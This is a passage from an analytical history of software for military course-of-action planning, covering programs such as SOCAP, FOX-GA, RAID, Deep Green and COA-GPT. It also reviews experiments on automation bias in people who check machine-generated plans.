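This was a reasonable way to save time. A plan of 500 tasks would need about 50 stops, and some problems are easier to see in the complete plan. But stepping through also let a user see which task had led to which, and the finished matrix was hard to read.

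A few good plans are also a weak basis for trust. Suppose one plan in 20 contains a serious error. A user who carefully steps through three plans has an 86 percent chance of finding nothing wrong. A user who then stops stepping through plans is relying on the review of the finished matrix to catch later errors. Neither trial planted errors to see whether officers would notice them, as later laboratory experiments on automation bias did.

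## Software that proposed options and predicted the enemy, 1990–2011

CADET needed an officer to draw a COA before it could start. Other research programs of the period tried to generate the COA or predict the enemy's response to it. The Army War College's *Knowledge-based planning model for courses of action generation* records four sessions in 1986 in which student officers explained to a computer scientist how planners design a scheme of maneuver. The officers thought some of what they described, such as the commander's intent, would be extremely hard to program.

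### SOCAP

SOCAP, the System for Operations Crisis Action Planning, came out of the same DARPA research program as DART. SRI International, a research institute in California, built it on SIPE-2, a general-purpose planning program that David Wilkins had developed there in the 1980s.

SIPE-2 worked from a library of operators. Each operator described one kind of action, including what must be true beforehand, what resources it needed and what it achieved. Given a goal, the program found the operators that would achieve it, picked one, and treated any unfinished steps as new goals. Desimone's *SOCAP* describes how this worked for a joint operation. The program first chose the type of mission, then identified the threats and their locations. Next it chose operations, major forces and destinations, and finally added the moves to get the forces there. The library held 50 to 100 operators, and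 a finished plan had 100 to 200 actions.

Users could make all, some or none of the choices themselves and leave the rest to the program. When they picked a unit for a task, SOCAP showed the constraints that had produced the list of candidates. Desimone thought the level-by-level method fitted the way officers plan, and found that officers particularly liked a map showing the operation day by day.

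SOCAP had serious weaknesses for a program meant to design operations. It could represent one action as coming before another, but not two actions that overlapped or started together. Without proper times, it also could not resolve conflicts over resources. It assigned a separate friendly unit to each enemy threat. If three small enemy forces were in one valley, SOCAP would send three units, where an officer might have sent one larger force. Most of the military planners who saw SOCAP asked how they could write and update operators themselves. SRI had no easy answer, because a new operator could interfere with the existing ones.

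SRI demonstrated SOCAP at Central Command and the Pentagon in early 1992. By then it had tested the program on one scenario, from the Armed Forces Staff College. Wilkins and Desimone (1993), in *Applying an AI Planner to Military Operations Planning*, still called it a prototype. SOCAP apparently never reached a trial with a working staff, so its technical problems did not come to light in one. Its sponsor went on to other tools, and BBN lists TARGET and a tool for air campaigns as the research program's next demonstrations.

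### Why ordinary search returns near-copies

Desimone also wanted a combat simulator that could compare SOCAP's plans and identify COAs that differed in kind. Asking a planning program for three plans does not ensure that they will differ in this way.

Suppose a program plans the Arden attack by choosing one of two axes, then one of three main efforts, one of three start times and one of ten gun positions. That makes 180 possible plans. Many programs make these choices in order and, when the user asks for another plan, change the most recent choice. The first ten plans then have the same axis, main effort and start time, and differ only in gun position. They score 0 on the measure of option diversity introduced earlier, which ignores gun positions.

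Searching for the best plans has a similar result. Suppose the best attack along the north road scores 90 out of 100, and moving a battery slightly produces two more plans that score 89 and 88. If the best crossing at the southern ford scores 80, the top three plans all use the north road, and a commander who distrusts that road sees no alternative among them.

Making the choices at random tends to vary the plans, but not reliably. Three random plans for Arden would all use the same axis one time in four. Karen Myers and Thomas Lee of SRI add, in *Generating Qualitatively Different Plans through Metatheoretic Biases* (1999), that the differences between random plans may mean nothing to the user and are hard to identify. They gave SIPE-2 a way to aim for different kinds of plan from the start.

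Their method needs a description of how the options differ. For travel, their test case, the description ranks a bus above a limousine for affordability and below it for comfort. A user who wants three plans picks the measures that matter, and the program divides each measure into thirds. It then randomly assigns each plan a different third of every measure as its target range. One plan might have to be cheap and fairly comfortable, and another expensive and uncomfortable. At each choice, an option gets 1 point for every measure on which it falls inside the plan's target range and loses points in proportion to its distance outside it. The program tries the highest-scoring option first but can fall back on the others, so the method never rules out a workable plan.

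To measure the results, Myers and Lee placed each plan on scales from 0 to 1 for cost, time and distance traveled, and calculated how far apart two plans were:

distance = √((difference in cost)² + (difference in time)² + (difference in distance traveled)²)

Two plans that differ by 0.4 in cost and 0.3 in time, and cover the same distance, are 0.5 apart. Averaging this gap over all pairs of plans in a set measures how widely the set is spread. Myers and Lee generated 3,200 sets of two to nine plans, a quarter of them at random. For sets of up to six plans, their method gave a wider spread than random generation and varied much less from one set to the next, but the advantage faded in larger sets.

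This is good evidence that the method beats random choice at spreading out trips, but weaker evidence about war plans. The method used affordability to choose trips and the test used cost to measure their spread, so some of the improvement was built in, and no users judged the plans. The formula also compares outcomes, whereas the measure used for Arden compares choices. If the north road and the ford led to the same losses in the same time, a formula based on losses and time would treat them as the same plan, although a commander would see two very different risks. *Generating Diverse Plans Using Quantitative and Qualitative Plan Distance Metrics* (Coman and Muñoz-Avila, 2011) explains that general measures of difference need little preparation but can miss what users care about, while measures that capture it may require a lot of work from experts in the field.

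Austin Tate's group at the University of Edinburgh left more of this work to the user. Tate, Dalton and Levine's *Generation of Multiple Qualitatively Different Plan Options* describes a demonstration of the group's planning program, O-Plan, on an imaginary island. The user filled in a table with a column for each COA and a row for each criterion, and created new columns by changing the tasks or the assumptions. In the demonstration, a commander has to help injured people in three cities before a deadline. Evacuating them in time is possible in clear weather and barely possible in a storm. An explosion at a power station then adds a gas leak and possible bombs to the tasks, and the plan runs past the deadline. The commander realizes that the injured can be treated without being evacuated and asks for a plan that sends medical teams to them, which meets the deadline.

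The person came up with the new option by questioning the task itself. O-Plan made the idea easy to test, but it would have kept planning evacuations if nobody had thought of an alternative. Neither Tate's group nor Myers and Lee reported a trial with a planning staff.

### FOX-GA and its companion

In *FOX-GA* (1998), Hayes and Schlabach presented a program of the same name that proposed courses of action (COAs) for a brigade attack. It used a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates breeding. The program wrote each COA as a string of 36 ones and zeros that recorded ten properties, such as how the battalions were arranged and how the brigade used its reserve. About 45 billion of the possible strings were valid COAs. FOX-GA started with random COAs, cut pairs of them at a random point and swapped the pieces to make two children, made a few random changes, and kept the fittest.

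The program measured each COA's fitness by running it against six scripted enemy COAs in a simple simulation and averaging the results. It simulated 300 battles a second, enough to evaluate 50 COAs. Hayes and Schlabach estimated that a staff needs 10 to 15 minutes to play one friendly COA against one enemy COA.

Left alone, a genetic algorithm fills its population with copies of its best solution. The usual remedy, called niching, protects solutions that differ from the best one, but the algorithm's measure of difference may make no sense to an officer. Hayes and Schlabach therefore defined families of COAs in advance, putting two COAs in the same family if they placed the same forces on the same avenues of approach. From each group of two parents and two children, FOX-GA kept the fittest COA and the fittest one from a different family. Users saw the best 10 to 20 COAs and picked three to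 five to develop.

A simpler search that improved random COAs step by step found COAs in 45 families, while FOX-GA found them in 23. But FOX-GA's COAs scored higher within any given family, and Hayes and Schlabach preferred fewer good options to many mediocre ones. That preference is sensible if the scores are right, but the scores came from the same simulation that FOX-GA had used to breed its COAs.

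Averaging over the six enemy COAs can also hide a disaster, as in this invented case:

| | Score against each of enemy COAs 1–5 | Score against enemy COA 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| COA X | 80 | 20 | 70 |
| COA Y | 69 | 69 | 69 |

FOX-GA would rank X first. An enemy who discovered X would choose the sixth response, and a cautious commander would therefore prefer Y.

Hayes and Schlabach reported that early users were enthusiastic, and they planned a detailed user test for the summer of 1998, but its results are hard to find. Caroline Hayes later published a test of a companion program, Weasel, which listed enemy COAs for FOX-GA to test its plans against. Weasel generated every arrangement of enemy units that fitted the analyst's assumptions and a set of rules. In *Weasel*, Hayes, Larson and Ravinder gave three scenarios to 18 people from the Army and Air Force and had two evaluators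 grade the resulting sets of enemy COAs. The program significantly improved the work of the 13 less experienced participants, bringing it close to the experts' level, but made no significant difference to the work of the five experts.

In one scenario, the COAs in which the enemy defended every approach were deliberately left out of Weasel's list. One participant made the same omission when working by hand. With Weasel, either three or five did (the paper gives both figures), and three of them were experts. Most of those who repeated the omission had written their own list before they saw Weasel's. Average grades did not fall, and the numbers are too small to prove much, but experience did not protect everyone from an incomplete list. Hayes and colleagues wrote that Weasel still needed much more development before anyone could assess it in daily work. FOX-GA and Weasel did what their designers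 intended on small problems. There is little sign that operational staffs ever had either program, and so no sign that they rejected them.

### Mapping the enemy as a system

The enemies in FOX-GA followed six scripts, but US Joint Forces Command, the Virginia headquarters that developed new methods for all the services, wanted to predict how a whole country would respond to pressure.

Its approach grew out of the Gulf War air campaign. David Deptula, one of Glosson's planners in Riyadh, argued that planners should choose targets for their effect on the enemy's behavior rather than the amount of destruction. In *Effects-Based Operations* (2001), he recalled that some Iraqi managers had shut down their own power plants to avoid an attack, so the planners achieved their aim of cutting the electricity at those plants without bombing them.

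Joint Forces Command extended this idea from power grids to societies. Its Operational Net Assessment combined a database with a staff process to describe an adversary as connected political, military, economic, social, infrastructure and information systems. Analysts entered the important people, places and organizations and the links between them. They then linked each effect the commander might want to a point to act on, an action to take there, and the means to carry it out. In an invented example, the effect is that a militia stops attacking ships, the point to act on is the bank that pays its fighters, and the action is to freeze the accounts. Software can store thousands of such links and find them quickly, but it cannot predict whether unpaid fighters will go home or start robbing ships for income.

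### Millennium Challenge 2002

The command tried out Operational Net Assessment and effects-based operations in Millennium Challenge, an exercise held in July and August 2002. The exercise cost about $250 million and involved some 13,500 people, with both live and simulated forces. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the Red side, which represented a Persian Gulf state. Malcolm Gladwell's *Blink* (2005) and Micah Zenko's *Red Team* (2015) describe the exercise at length.

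The American side, Blue, sent an ultimatum that amounted to a demand for surrender. Van Riper expected an attack and decided to strike first. Red sent messages by motorcycle courier and light signal instead of using radios that Blue could intercept. Then it fired more cruise missiles from land, ships and aircraft than the fleet's defenses could stop, and sent in small boats, some on suicide missions. Accounts put Blue's simulated losses at 16 to 19 ships, including an aircraft carrier.

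The controllers restored the fleet and continued the exercise. They told Red to leave air-defense equipment where Blue could destroy it and forbade Red to shoot at the aircraft bringing in Blue's troops. They also rejected Van Riper's request to use chemical weapons. When he found that his staff was getting instructions that contradicted his, he stepped down as commander and stayed on as an adviser. Afterward he complained publicly that the exercise had been scripted for Blue to win.

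General William Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, denied that anyone had rigged the exercise. The organizers said they had many things to test besides the opening battle and had the live troops for only a short time. General Peter Pace, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued that it was better to return "killed" troops to the exercise and get thirteen more days of experiments than to let them sit idle.

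This defense justifies refloating the ships, but not the later restrictions on Red if the command wanted to test its methods against a free opponent. The command conceded in its final report that Red's free play was "constrained to the point where the end state was scripted". Blue's success under those restrictions was therefore not evidence that Operational Net Assessment worked.

The opening battle is evidence against it, since Blue had the database and was still surprised. But this is a single case, and a staff without the database might have been surprised too. The exercise had no such staff for comparison. Joint Forces Command nevertheless kept promoting both methods to other headquarters.

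### General Mattis's order

General James Mattis took over Joint Forces Command in November 2007. In a memorandum of August 14, 2008, he ordered it to stop using, sponsoring or exporting effects-based operations, Operational Net Assessment and the related system-of-systems analysis. Mattis argued that these methods required planners to predict events and know the enemy better than anyone could. He also thought they encouraged micromanagement, put staffs rather than commanders in charge, and confused people with their vocabulary. He partly blamed similar ideas for Israel's difficulties in Lebanon in 2006. But he accepted that such analysis could work for targeting closed systems such as power grids, where planners can measure the effects.

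Air Force officers objected to Mattis's rejection of effects-based operations. In *Effects-Based Operations: Combat Proven* (2009), Mason Carpenter and William Andrews defended the approach by citing its record in air campaigns since 1991, and argued that Mattis was condemning a sound idea because others had misused it. Tomislav Ruby similarly argued in *Effects-Based Operations: More Important Than Ever* (2008) that planners should think about effects and can do so without perfect prediction. Van Riper sided with Mattis in an article titled "There Was No Baby in the Bathwater."

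The two sides disagreed less than they appeared to. The defenders' best examples came from air campaigns, and Mattis had made an exception for the targeting of physical networks. His main complaint was about predicting how people would behave. Pratt and Franceschini (2009) inadvertently support him on that point in *Use of Modeling and Simulation in Time-Critical Planning/Replanning*. They wanted commanders to use computer models of culture and society and regretted that people so often discounted them, but they admitted that such models had "little or no traditional validation or experimental basis".

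Operational Net Assessment lost the support of its sponsor, Joint Forces Command, because the command's new leader, Mattis, did not trust it. His distrust had a technical basis, but his memorandum relied on experience and argument and included no measurements of how often the predictions had come true. The Pentagon closed Joint Forces Command in 2011.

### RAID against human teams

DARPA's Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making (RAID) program, which ran from 2004 to 2008, tried to predict the actions of a far smaller enemy over a far shorter time. Its software estimated where groups of insurgents in a city would move and shoot over the next half hour, and suggested how an infantry company might respond. One part of the software used approximate game theory to work out each side's best moves given the other's likely replies. Another looked for feints, decoys and hidden forces.

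In 2005, DARPA compared RAID with a human staff in two experiments, described in *Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006). Live players fought two-hour battles in an Army simulation, with 18 four-person teams and five armored vehicles on the American side against 20 teams of three insurgents. The same American commander fought each scenario twice, several days apart and in varying order, once with RAID and once with a staff of four experienced people who supplied the same kinds of predictions. The five people who played the insurgents did not know which they were facing, and said afterward that they could not tell.

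The experimenters scored how well the commander carried out the mission, using measures such as time taken and casualties, and checked the predictions against what the insurgents did. RAID predicted enemy positions more accurately than the staff did. Commanders also scored higher on average with RAID and did better with it in 11 of the 18 pairs.

Winning 11 of 18 pairs is weak evidence that RAID was better than the staff. If the two were equally good, RAID would win at least that many about 24 percent of the time, and the 95 percent range for its true win rate runs from roughly 39 to 80 percent. But DARPA's goal was to match the human staff, and a commander at that level normally has no such staff, so a program about as good as four experts would be worth having.

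The larger reservation is that both sides could see every unit's true location, strength and movement at all times, "much like a chess game", in Ownby and Kott's words. This suited a program that calculates moves, but it removed much of what makes urban fighting hard, since insurgents depend on hiding. It also left the part of the program that looked for hidden forces with very little to find. The simulation paused every 15 minutes so that the commander could receive new predictions, which a real battle would not do. Ownby and Kott acknowledged these limits and planned to cut the initial information about enemy positions to about 25 percent in later phases.

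RAID also needed machine-readable data and could not use spoken or written reports. Its designers were building for a future army that would have such data. *Kinetic and Cyber* (Kott, Buchler and Schaefer, 2015) likewise calls RAID's subject "intentionally narrow". Within those limits RAID did not fail technically, and it ran for its planned term. According to *Real time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision making (RAID)*, a draft Wikipedia article and therefore a weak source, the armed forces and defense agencies had funded 18 projects with a descendant of the software by 2021. This research funding shows that sponsors were still interested, but not that units used the software in operations.

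### Deep Green

DARPA began Deep Green in 2008 under Colonel John Surdu. The name alluded to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that had beaten the world chess champion, but Surdu wanted commanders to keep making the choices. An officer would sketch options for each side on a screen, and a tool called Sketch to Plan would turn the sketches into plans a computer could simulate. Blitzkrieg, a fast simulation, would run the options against each other to produce many possible futures. Crystal Ball would compare these futures with reports from the battle, estimate which were becoming more likely, and alert the commander to upcoming decisions. Sketch to Decide would let the commander explore where each decision might lead.

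With three friendly options, three enemy options and two possible outcomes for each combination, one decision point gives 18 possible futures, and three in a row give 5,832, so the program must keep discarding those that events have ruled out. Pratt and Franceschini, who worked for SAIC, one of Deep Green's contractors, describe a way to do this using a "futures graph". When a report contradicts the existing data or adds something new, the system reruns only the parts of the graph that depend on it, then checks whether the current plan still works. They wanted a person to approve any change of plan.

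This design addresses rigidity because the staff would have prepared alternatives before the plan broke down. The options would have been more diverse only if the officers drew different ones. The design also depended on accurate incoming data. Pratt and Franceschini admit to a "leap of faith" in assuming that reliable software would exist to turn ordinary reports into structured records.

The sketching part of the system has the best public evidence that it worked. In 2010 Tracy Hammond and colleagues at Texas A&M University described a program that recognized 485 hand-drawn military symbols. For 90 percent of nearly 6,000 test drawings, the right symbol was among the program's first three guesses. At that rate, an officer who sketched 30 symbols would still have to correct about three and choose among the guesses for some of the others. Developers also worked on the simulation and on methods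 for managing the futures, but no published trial appears to show commanders fighting a battle with the complete system.

DARPA's funding for Deep Green seems to have ended around 2011. No public document explains why, so it is hard to say whether the program failed technically or lost its sponsor. Distrust among users is the least likely cause, since units never received it. Missing data was probably one obstacle. Deep Green, like RAID, needed a continuous digital picture of both sides, and the Army had expected to get much of it from Future Combat Systems, a program of networked vehicles and sensors that the Pentagon canceled in 2009.

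## Experiments on people who check a machine's plan, 1994–2026

The designers of FOX-GA, RAID and Deep Green left the final decision to a person, who was supposed to notice when the program was wrong. The most direct test of whether people do notice comes from airline flight planning. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) asked 30 airline pilots to replan flights around storms using one of three versions of a planning program. In one case, the program proposed a poor plan.

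### Three versions of one program

Pilots often have to change their route in flight because a storm moves or an airport closes. The new route must be safe, but it should also save fuel and time and avoid turbulence. Aircraft mostly follow fixed airways between navigation points, and the network offers a great many ways around a large storm.

In every version of the program, pilots saw the current and forecast weather on a map and could compare up to four routes. The program worked out fuel, arrival time and the best altitudes for each. The versions differed in whether the pilot or the program came up with the route. In the sketching version, the pilot built a route by clicking on one navigation point after another. In the request version, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and have the program search for the shortest route within them. In the third version, the program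 ran this search as soon as it detected a problem, with the limits set to no turbulence and no rain, and showed its route before the pilot had done anything. The pilot could still change the limits or sketch another route.

Ten pilots used each version. They had flown an average of 9,300 hours as commercial pilots. Each pilot spent about an hour and a half learning the program, then worked through the same four cases in the same order while thinking aloud.

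### The route between two storms

The third case was a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio with thunderstorms scattered along the way. Some storms reached 43,000 feet, but the aircraft could climb only to 33,000. With its limits set to allow no turbulence or rain, the program proposed an eastern route between two severe storms. It treated the forecast as certain, so it did not account for the possibility that the storms would grow together. With looser limits, it found a western route that the experimenters considered much more reasonable.

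| Pilots, out of 10 | Sketching only | Program answers on request | Program proposes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| First case: worked out routes on both sides of the storm | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| First case: took the program's route, which was reasonable | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Third case: worked out routes in more than one direction | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Third case: took the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |

*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report by Smith, McCoy and colleagues on the same experiment, states that one of the designs "caused four times as many pilots" to accept a poor change of route. The numbers are too small to show that the design caused the difference. If the design had no effect, groups of ten would still show a gap as large as four pilots against one about 30 percent of the time. Layton and colleagues published no significance test for that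 result.

### How an early proposal changes the search

The evidence from the first case is much stronger. A line of storms lay across the route from Portland to the Chicago area, and all 30 pilots went north of it. Of the 20 who could get a route from the program, 18 took the one it offered, which passed fairly close to the storms. Only two of the ten who sketched their own routes chose that one, and six stayed farther from the storms. Chance alone would produce such a large difference less than once in 200 experiments.

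Layton and colleagues attribute the difference to the way the sketchers built the route one leg at a time. At one navigation point the sketchers had to choose between turning toward the destination and continuing north of the storms, so they enlarged the map and could see how close the shorter leg came to the forecast storms. Several then wondered aloud what would happen if the storms moved. Most of the other pilots had no reason to look closely at that turn. They looked at a finished route on a map of the whole country, saw that it missed the storms and saved fuel, and accepted it.

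On this account, an early proposal changes what people look for as well as what they choose. Layton and colleagues object to calling this "overreliance" because the label does not explain how it happens. The third case supports their objection. Of the ten pilots who saw the program's proposal first, nine worked out an alternative in another direction, more than in either of the other groups, so they were not accepting the proposal blindly. But several then found moderate turbulence near the end of their western alternative, rejected that route for this reason alone, and went back to the program's eastern route without examining its risks in the same way. One said afterward that he would prefer the western route.

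A staff at Arden could make the same mistake. Suppose a program proposes the north road, and the planners also sketch a crossing at the southern ford. They find that the ford is slow and return to the north road without asking whether the enemy's reserve will stay where the scouts last saw it. Their record would still show two options and a comparison.

This explanation rests mainly on what the pilots said as they worked, and a pilot who did not mention uncertainty may still have thought about it. The experimenters also recorded which displays each pilot opened, and the counts differed little between the versions. In the third case, all 30 pilots looked at the weather radar. The proposal seems to have affected what they asked about the radar picture more than whether they looked at it.

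Layton and colleagues predicted that early proposals would make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but they did not expect the effect in the first case. They admit that, as designers, they had overlooked the uncertainty in that case, just as the pilots did.

The team repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan and follow flights from the ground. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) drew on both groups in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* and concluded that a suggestion shown early in a person's own evaluation can influence both how they assess the situation and how they judge the alternatives. They described keeping a person "in the loop" as the typical safeguard against a program's blind spots, and argued that how well it works depends heavily on the program's design.

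### When sketching did worse

The ten pilots who sketched their own routes without the program's search did worse in the second case, a flight from Oakland to Joliet. The storm looked smaller to the south, but the southern route had headwinds. Four of the ten went south, which took about 3 percent more fuel and eight more minutes than going north. Three of the ten never looked at the wind map. Nineteen of the 20 pilots with access to the program's search went north.

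In the third case, one sketcher flew all the way around the eastern side of the storms and used 24 percent more fuel than the western route needed. Another chose the poor eastern route without any suggestion from the program. Planning leg by leg had made other pilots more careful in the first case, but here it led this pilot to avoid the nearest storm at each navigation point without ever comparing the whole route with one to the west.

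The version made no clear difference in the fourth case, which had far fewer plausible routes. The version's effect therefore seems to depend on how hard it is to search for alternatives by hand.

Layton and colleagues suggested keeping the search but having the program show the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot would have to look at the weather to choose between them. They did not test this design, and they warned that pilots might fixate on the routes offered and miss a better one, or fail to notice that all of them were poor.

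### Programs that comment on a person's draft

A critiquing tool reverses the order of work, so that the person does the task and the program comments on mistakes. *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology*, a 1990s study by Guerlain, Smith and colleagues that went online in 2020, compared the two arrangements in a blood laboratory. The 32 participants, all certified technologists, had to identify antibodies in a patient's blood by ruling out candidates one by one from a table of test reactions. One version of the program completed parts of the analysis when asked, while the other commented on mistakes as the technologist did the analysis.

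Technologists who used the version that did the work for them made 29 percent more errors than those who used the version that critiqued their work. Guerlain and colleagues called this a pilot study, and the comparison does not show how either group would have done without the program.

A later program that critiqued people's work on the same task tended to improve their results, even on a case that its knowledge base did not fully cover. People who have just done the analysis can compare the program's comments with their own reasoning, and they can still rely on that reasoning if the program misses a problem.

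Critiquing also has drawbacks. It saves less time because the person has to do the work first. People also adapt to the critic. In the 1990s, four professional designers of telephone menus learned to anticipate a critiquing program's comments and took steps to avoid them. A staff might learn to draw courses of action that raise no warnings, whether or not they are good.

More recent design research favors a similar order. In a doctoral thesis at the University of Munich, Zhang concluded that AI recommendations can help, but that programs should support smaller steps first and give recommendations toward the end of a decision.

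Alaska Airlines tried a tool of roughly this kind in 2020. The program, called Flyways, alerts dispatchers to possible improvements while they plan a route, such as a small change that would catch a better wind. Dispatchers accepted 32 percent of its suggestions during a six-month trial, according to Aerospace America. This shows that experienced people do not approve everything a program sends them, but not whether they rejected the right suggestions. Also, a dispatcher who already has a workable route loses little by ignoring an alert.

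### Bad advice and missing warnings

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of error in automation bias. In an error of commission, a person follows bad advice without checking it or despite evidence against it. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not point it out. If an officer approves a draft plan without noticing that it lacks an order of march, the error of omission is the officer's failure to notice, not the gap in the plan.

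Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested 80 student volunteers in a basic flight simulator. Half had an automated aid and half relied on the instruments alone, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). The researchers' 1999 paper, *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, reported that students without the aid responded correctly to 97 percent of a set of events, while students whose aid failed to announce those events responded correctly to 59 percent. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about two-thirds of the time.

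The aid helped when it worked properly. In *Automation*, a NASA report on this research, Skitka found that students with the aid responded correctly to 89 percent of these events, compared with 84 percent for students without it. The aid therefore raised the rate of correct responses by about five percentage points when it worked and lowered it by 38 when it missed something. On those figures, it would do more harm than good if it missed more than about 12 percent of events, assuming that all events matter equally. In a war plan they do not, because one forgotten minefield can outweigh many small improvements.

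In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone and trained some of them about automation bias. The training reduced errors of commission (following bad advice) but not errors of omission (missing a problem because the machine gave no warning). That is plausible, because bad advice gives a trained person something specific to check, while catching a missing warning requires them to keep checking everything, even when nothing seems wrong.

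Adding a second person did not help either, as crews in the experiment were as likely as people working alone to make both kinds of error. If two people each missed 40 percent of problems independently, both would miss the same problem only 16 percent of the time. But people who watch the same display and expect the same warning apparently do not miss problems independently.

### Experience and explanations

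Layton and colleagues found no relationship between the pilots' performance and the amount or type of their flying experience. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), the main review of this research, by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, found automation bias in experts as well as beginners. It also concluded that training cannot prevent this bias, a stronger claim than the crew experiment suggests, since training reduced errors of commission there.

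Experience with AI may have a different effect from experience with the task. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), a national security experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft and could change their answers after seeing a recommendation attributed to either a person or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to trust it too much, and this tendency leveled off among the most knowledgeable.

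This supports teaching officers more than the basics, but the experiment compared people who already differed in their knowledge rather than training them. The participants were also members of the public, and making a single identification is far simpler than checking a plan. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) nevertheless treats automation bias as a practical danger, because it weakens a user's ability to control an AI system even when a person formally makes the decision.

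In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) gave people mazes to solve with an AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze without help. Mazes are unusually easy to check because anyone can follow a proposed path and see where it hits a wall. An explanation of a war plan is harder to check. At Arden, a program could truthfully explain that the north road is the fastest route, but the explanation would not mention the ford missing from its map.

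### Reviewing drafts from a language model

In the flight experiments, people checked a route or a warning. Language models produce whole documents, and a reader can find every sentence reasonable and still overlook errors or omissions.

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Joshua Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors catch errors in AI-written drafts. In a simulation, 20 primary-care doctors answered 18 patient messages, starting from AI drafts, four of which contained errors. Only one doctor dealt with all four. On average, the doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors, and they sent between 35 and 45 percent of the faulty drafts unedited. They missed these errors even though they were qualified to spot them and were checking short messages rather than a plan of many pages. But no group wrote replies without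 the drafts, so the study does not show how many errors the doctors would have made on their own.

Drafting may also affect what people remember. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people remember words they produce better than words they only read. For *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT had 54 people write short essays in three groups, using ChatGPT, a search engine, or no tool. After the first session, 15 of the 18 people in the ChatGPT group could not correctly quote a sentence from their own essay, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups. About half of the ChatGPT group felt that the essay was fully theirs, while nearly everyone who worked without a tool did.

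The gap in quoting narrowed in later sessions, when participants knew the question was coming, so at least part of it reflected attention rather than ability. Quoting a sentence is also a poor test of understanding, because a commander needs to know the reasons for an order, not its exact wording.

Eighteen participants returned for a fourth session, in which they swapped methods and wrote on a topic they had already covered. Most of those who switched from writing unaided to using ChatGPT could quote their essays, while most of those who switched from ChatGPT to writing unaided could not. This fits the idea that people should work on a problem before they see a machine's draft, but with nine people in each group, the evidence is weak.

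The officers who struggled to read CADET's matrices had a related problem, although CADET had at least started from their own sketch. Nobody appears to have tested whether Eisenhower's claim about planning holds for officers who edit a model's draft, or to have removed an essential item from such a draft and counted how many reviewers noticed.

### How far the results apply to a planning staff

The pilots and dispatchers are the closest match to military planners. They were professionals who had to weigh several aims against an uncertain forecast, and the program made a kind of error that could easily occur in a war plan. But each pilot worked alone, on a problem that took perhaps 20 minutes, with no opponent trying to deceive them. The students in the simulator were watching for events rather than planning, and a doctor's reply or a school-style essay is much simpler than an operation order.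 The percentages from these studies should not be used to predict how many errors a military staff would miss.

Time pressure probably makes checking worse. Parasuraman and Manzey found that people become complacent about automation when manual tasks compete with it for their attention. The pilots had only one task, while a brigade staff officer at night may be checking a plan, answering the radio and briefing the next shift all at once. If a staff adopts a program to save time, its officers may also have less time to check a plan than they used to have to write one.

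A staff also has advantages that the experiments left out. Its supply, artillery and intelligence officers know different things and worry about different failures, so they should be less likely to miss the same problem than two crew members watching one display. That advantage could shrink if they all begin with the same finished draft. The officers will also face the consequences of the plan, which gives them a stronger reason to check it than a volunteer has.

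Medical researchers face the same difficulty in applying laboratory results. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025), a paper on AI tools for clinicians, criticizes judging such tools by trust, acceptance or performance on the narrow task the AI was trained for, and calls for studies in realistic working conditions. For a planning staff, that would mean a full exercise with a tired night shift, a deadline and errors planted in the draft, including at least one omission.

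## Language models in planning staffs, 2024–2026

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. It relies on patterns learned from an enormous amount of text, including published doctrine and military history, rather than on rules its developers wrote for tasks such as crossing a river. It applies those patterns to its context, which is all the material available to it while it answers. To get a course of action (COA), a planner puts the order, details of the forces and terrain, and a description of the answer the model should give in the context.

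### COA-GPT

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) includes the prompt for an early system built at the Army Research Laboratory. The prompt told OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to act as a commander's assistant and give every friendly unit one of two commands: move to a point and fight anything on the way, or engage a particular enemy unit. Five sentences on doctrine listed six forms of maneuver, four offensive tasks and three defensive ones. The rest of the prompt gave the mission (cross a river, destroy the enemy and seize an objective), the names and coordinates of four bridges, and the type and position of every unit. Another version added a satellite image showing where the forces were.

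The model answered with a name for the course of action (COA), a short description of the strategy and a list of commands that a simulation could run. It also had to explain why the COA was feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable, which are four of the Army's five screening criteria. A model can write a convincing sentence on each criterion even if the COA fails it, so a staff would still have to screen the COA.

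A user could then comment in plain English and get a revised COA. Goecks and Waytowich made the same two comments every time to keep the comparison fair. The first was to send both friendly aviation units against the enemy's aviation units. The second was to assign only the scouts to one bridge and split the other ground units into two groups, one for each enemy artillery unit.

The researchers tested COA-GPT's courses of action (COAs) in a modified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game, with 16 friendly units against 17 enemy units. A COA earned 10 points for each friendly unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each friendly unit lost or sent back over a bridge. Each version of the system produced five COAs, and the researchers ran each COA ten times. The best version's average score was 3.4 percent below that of a human expert who played the scenario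 15 times. COA-GPT also beat earlier AI programs, one of which had trained on 112,000 simulated battles.

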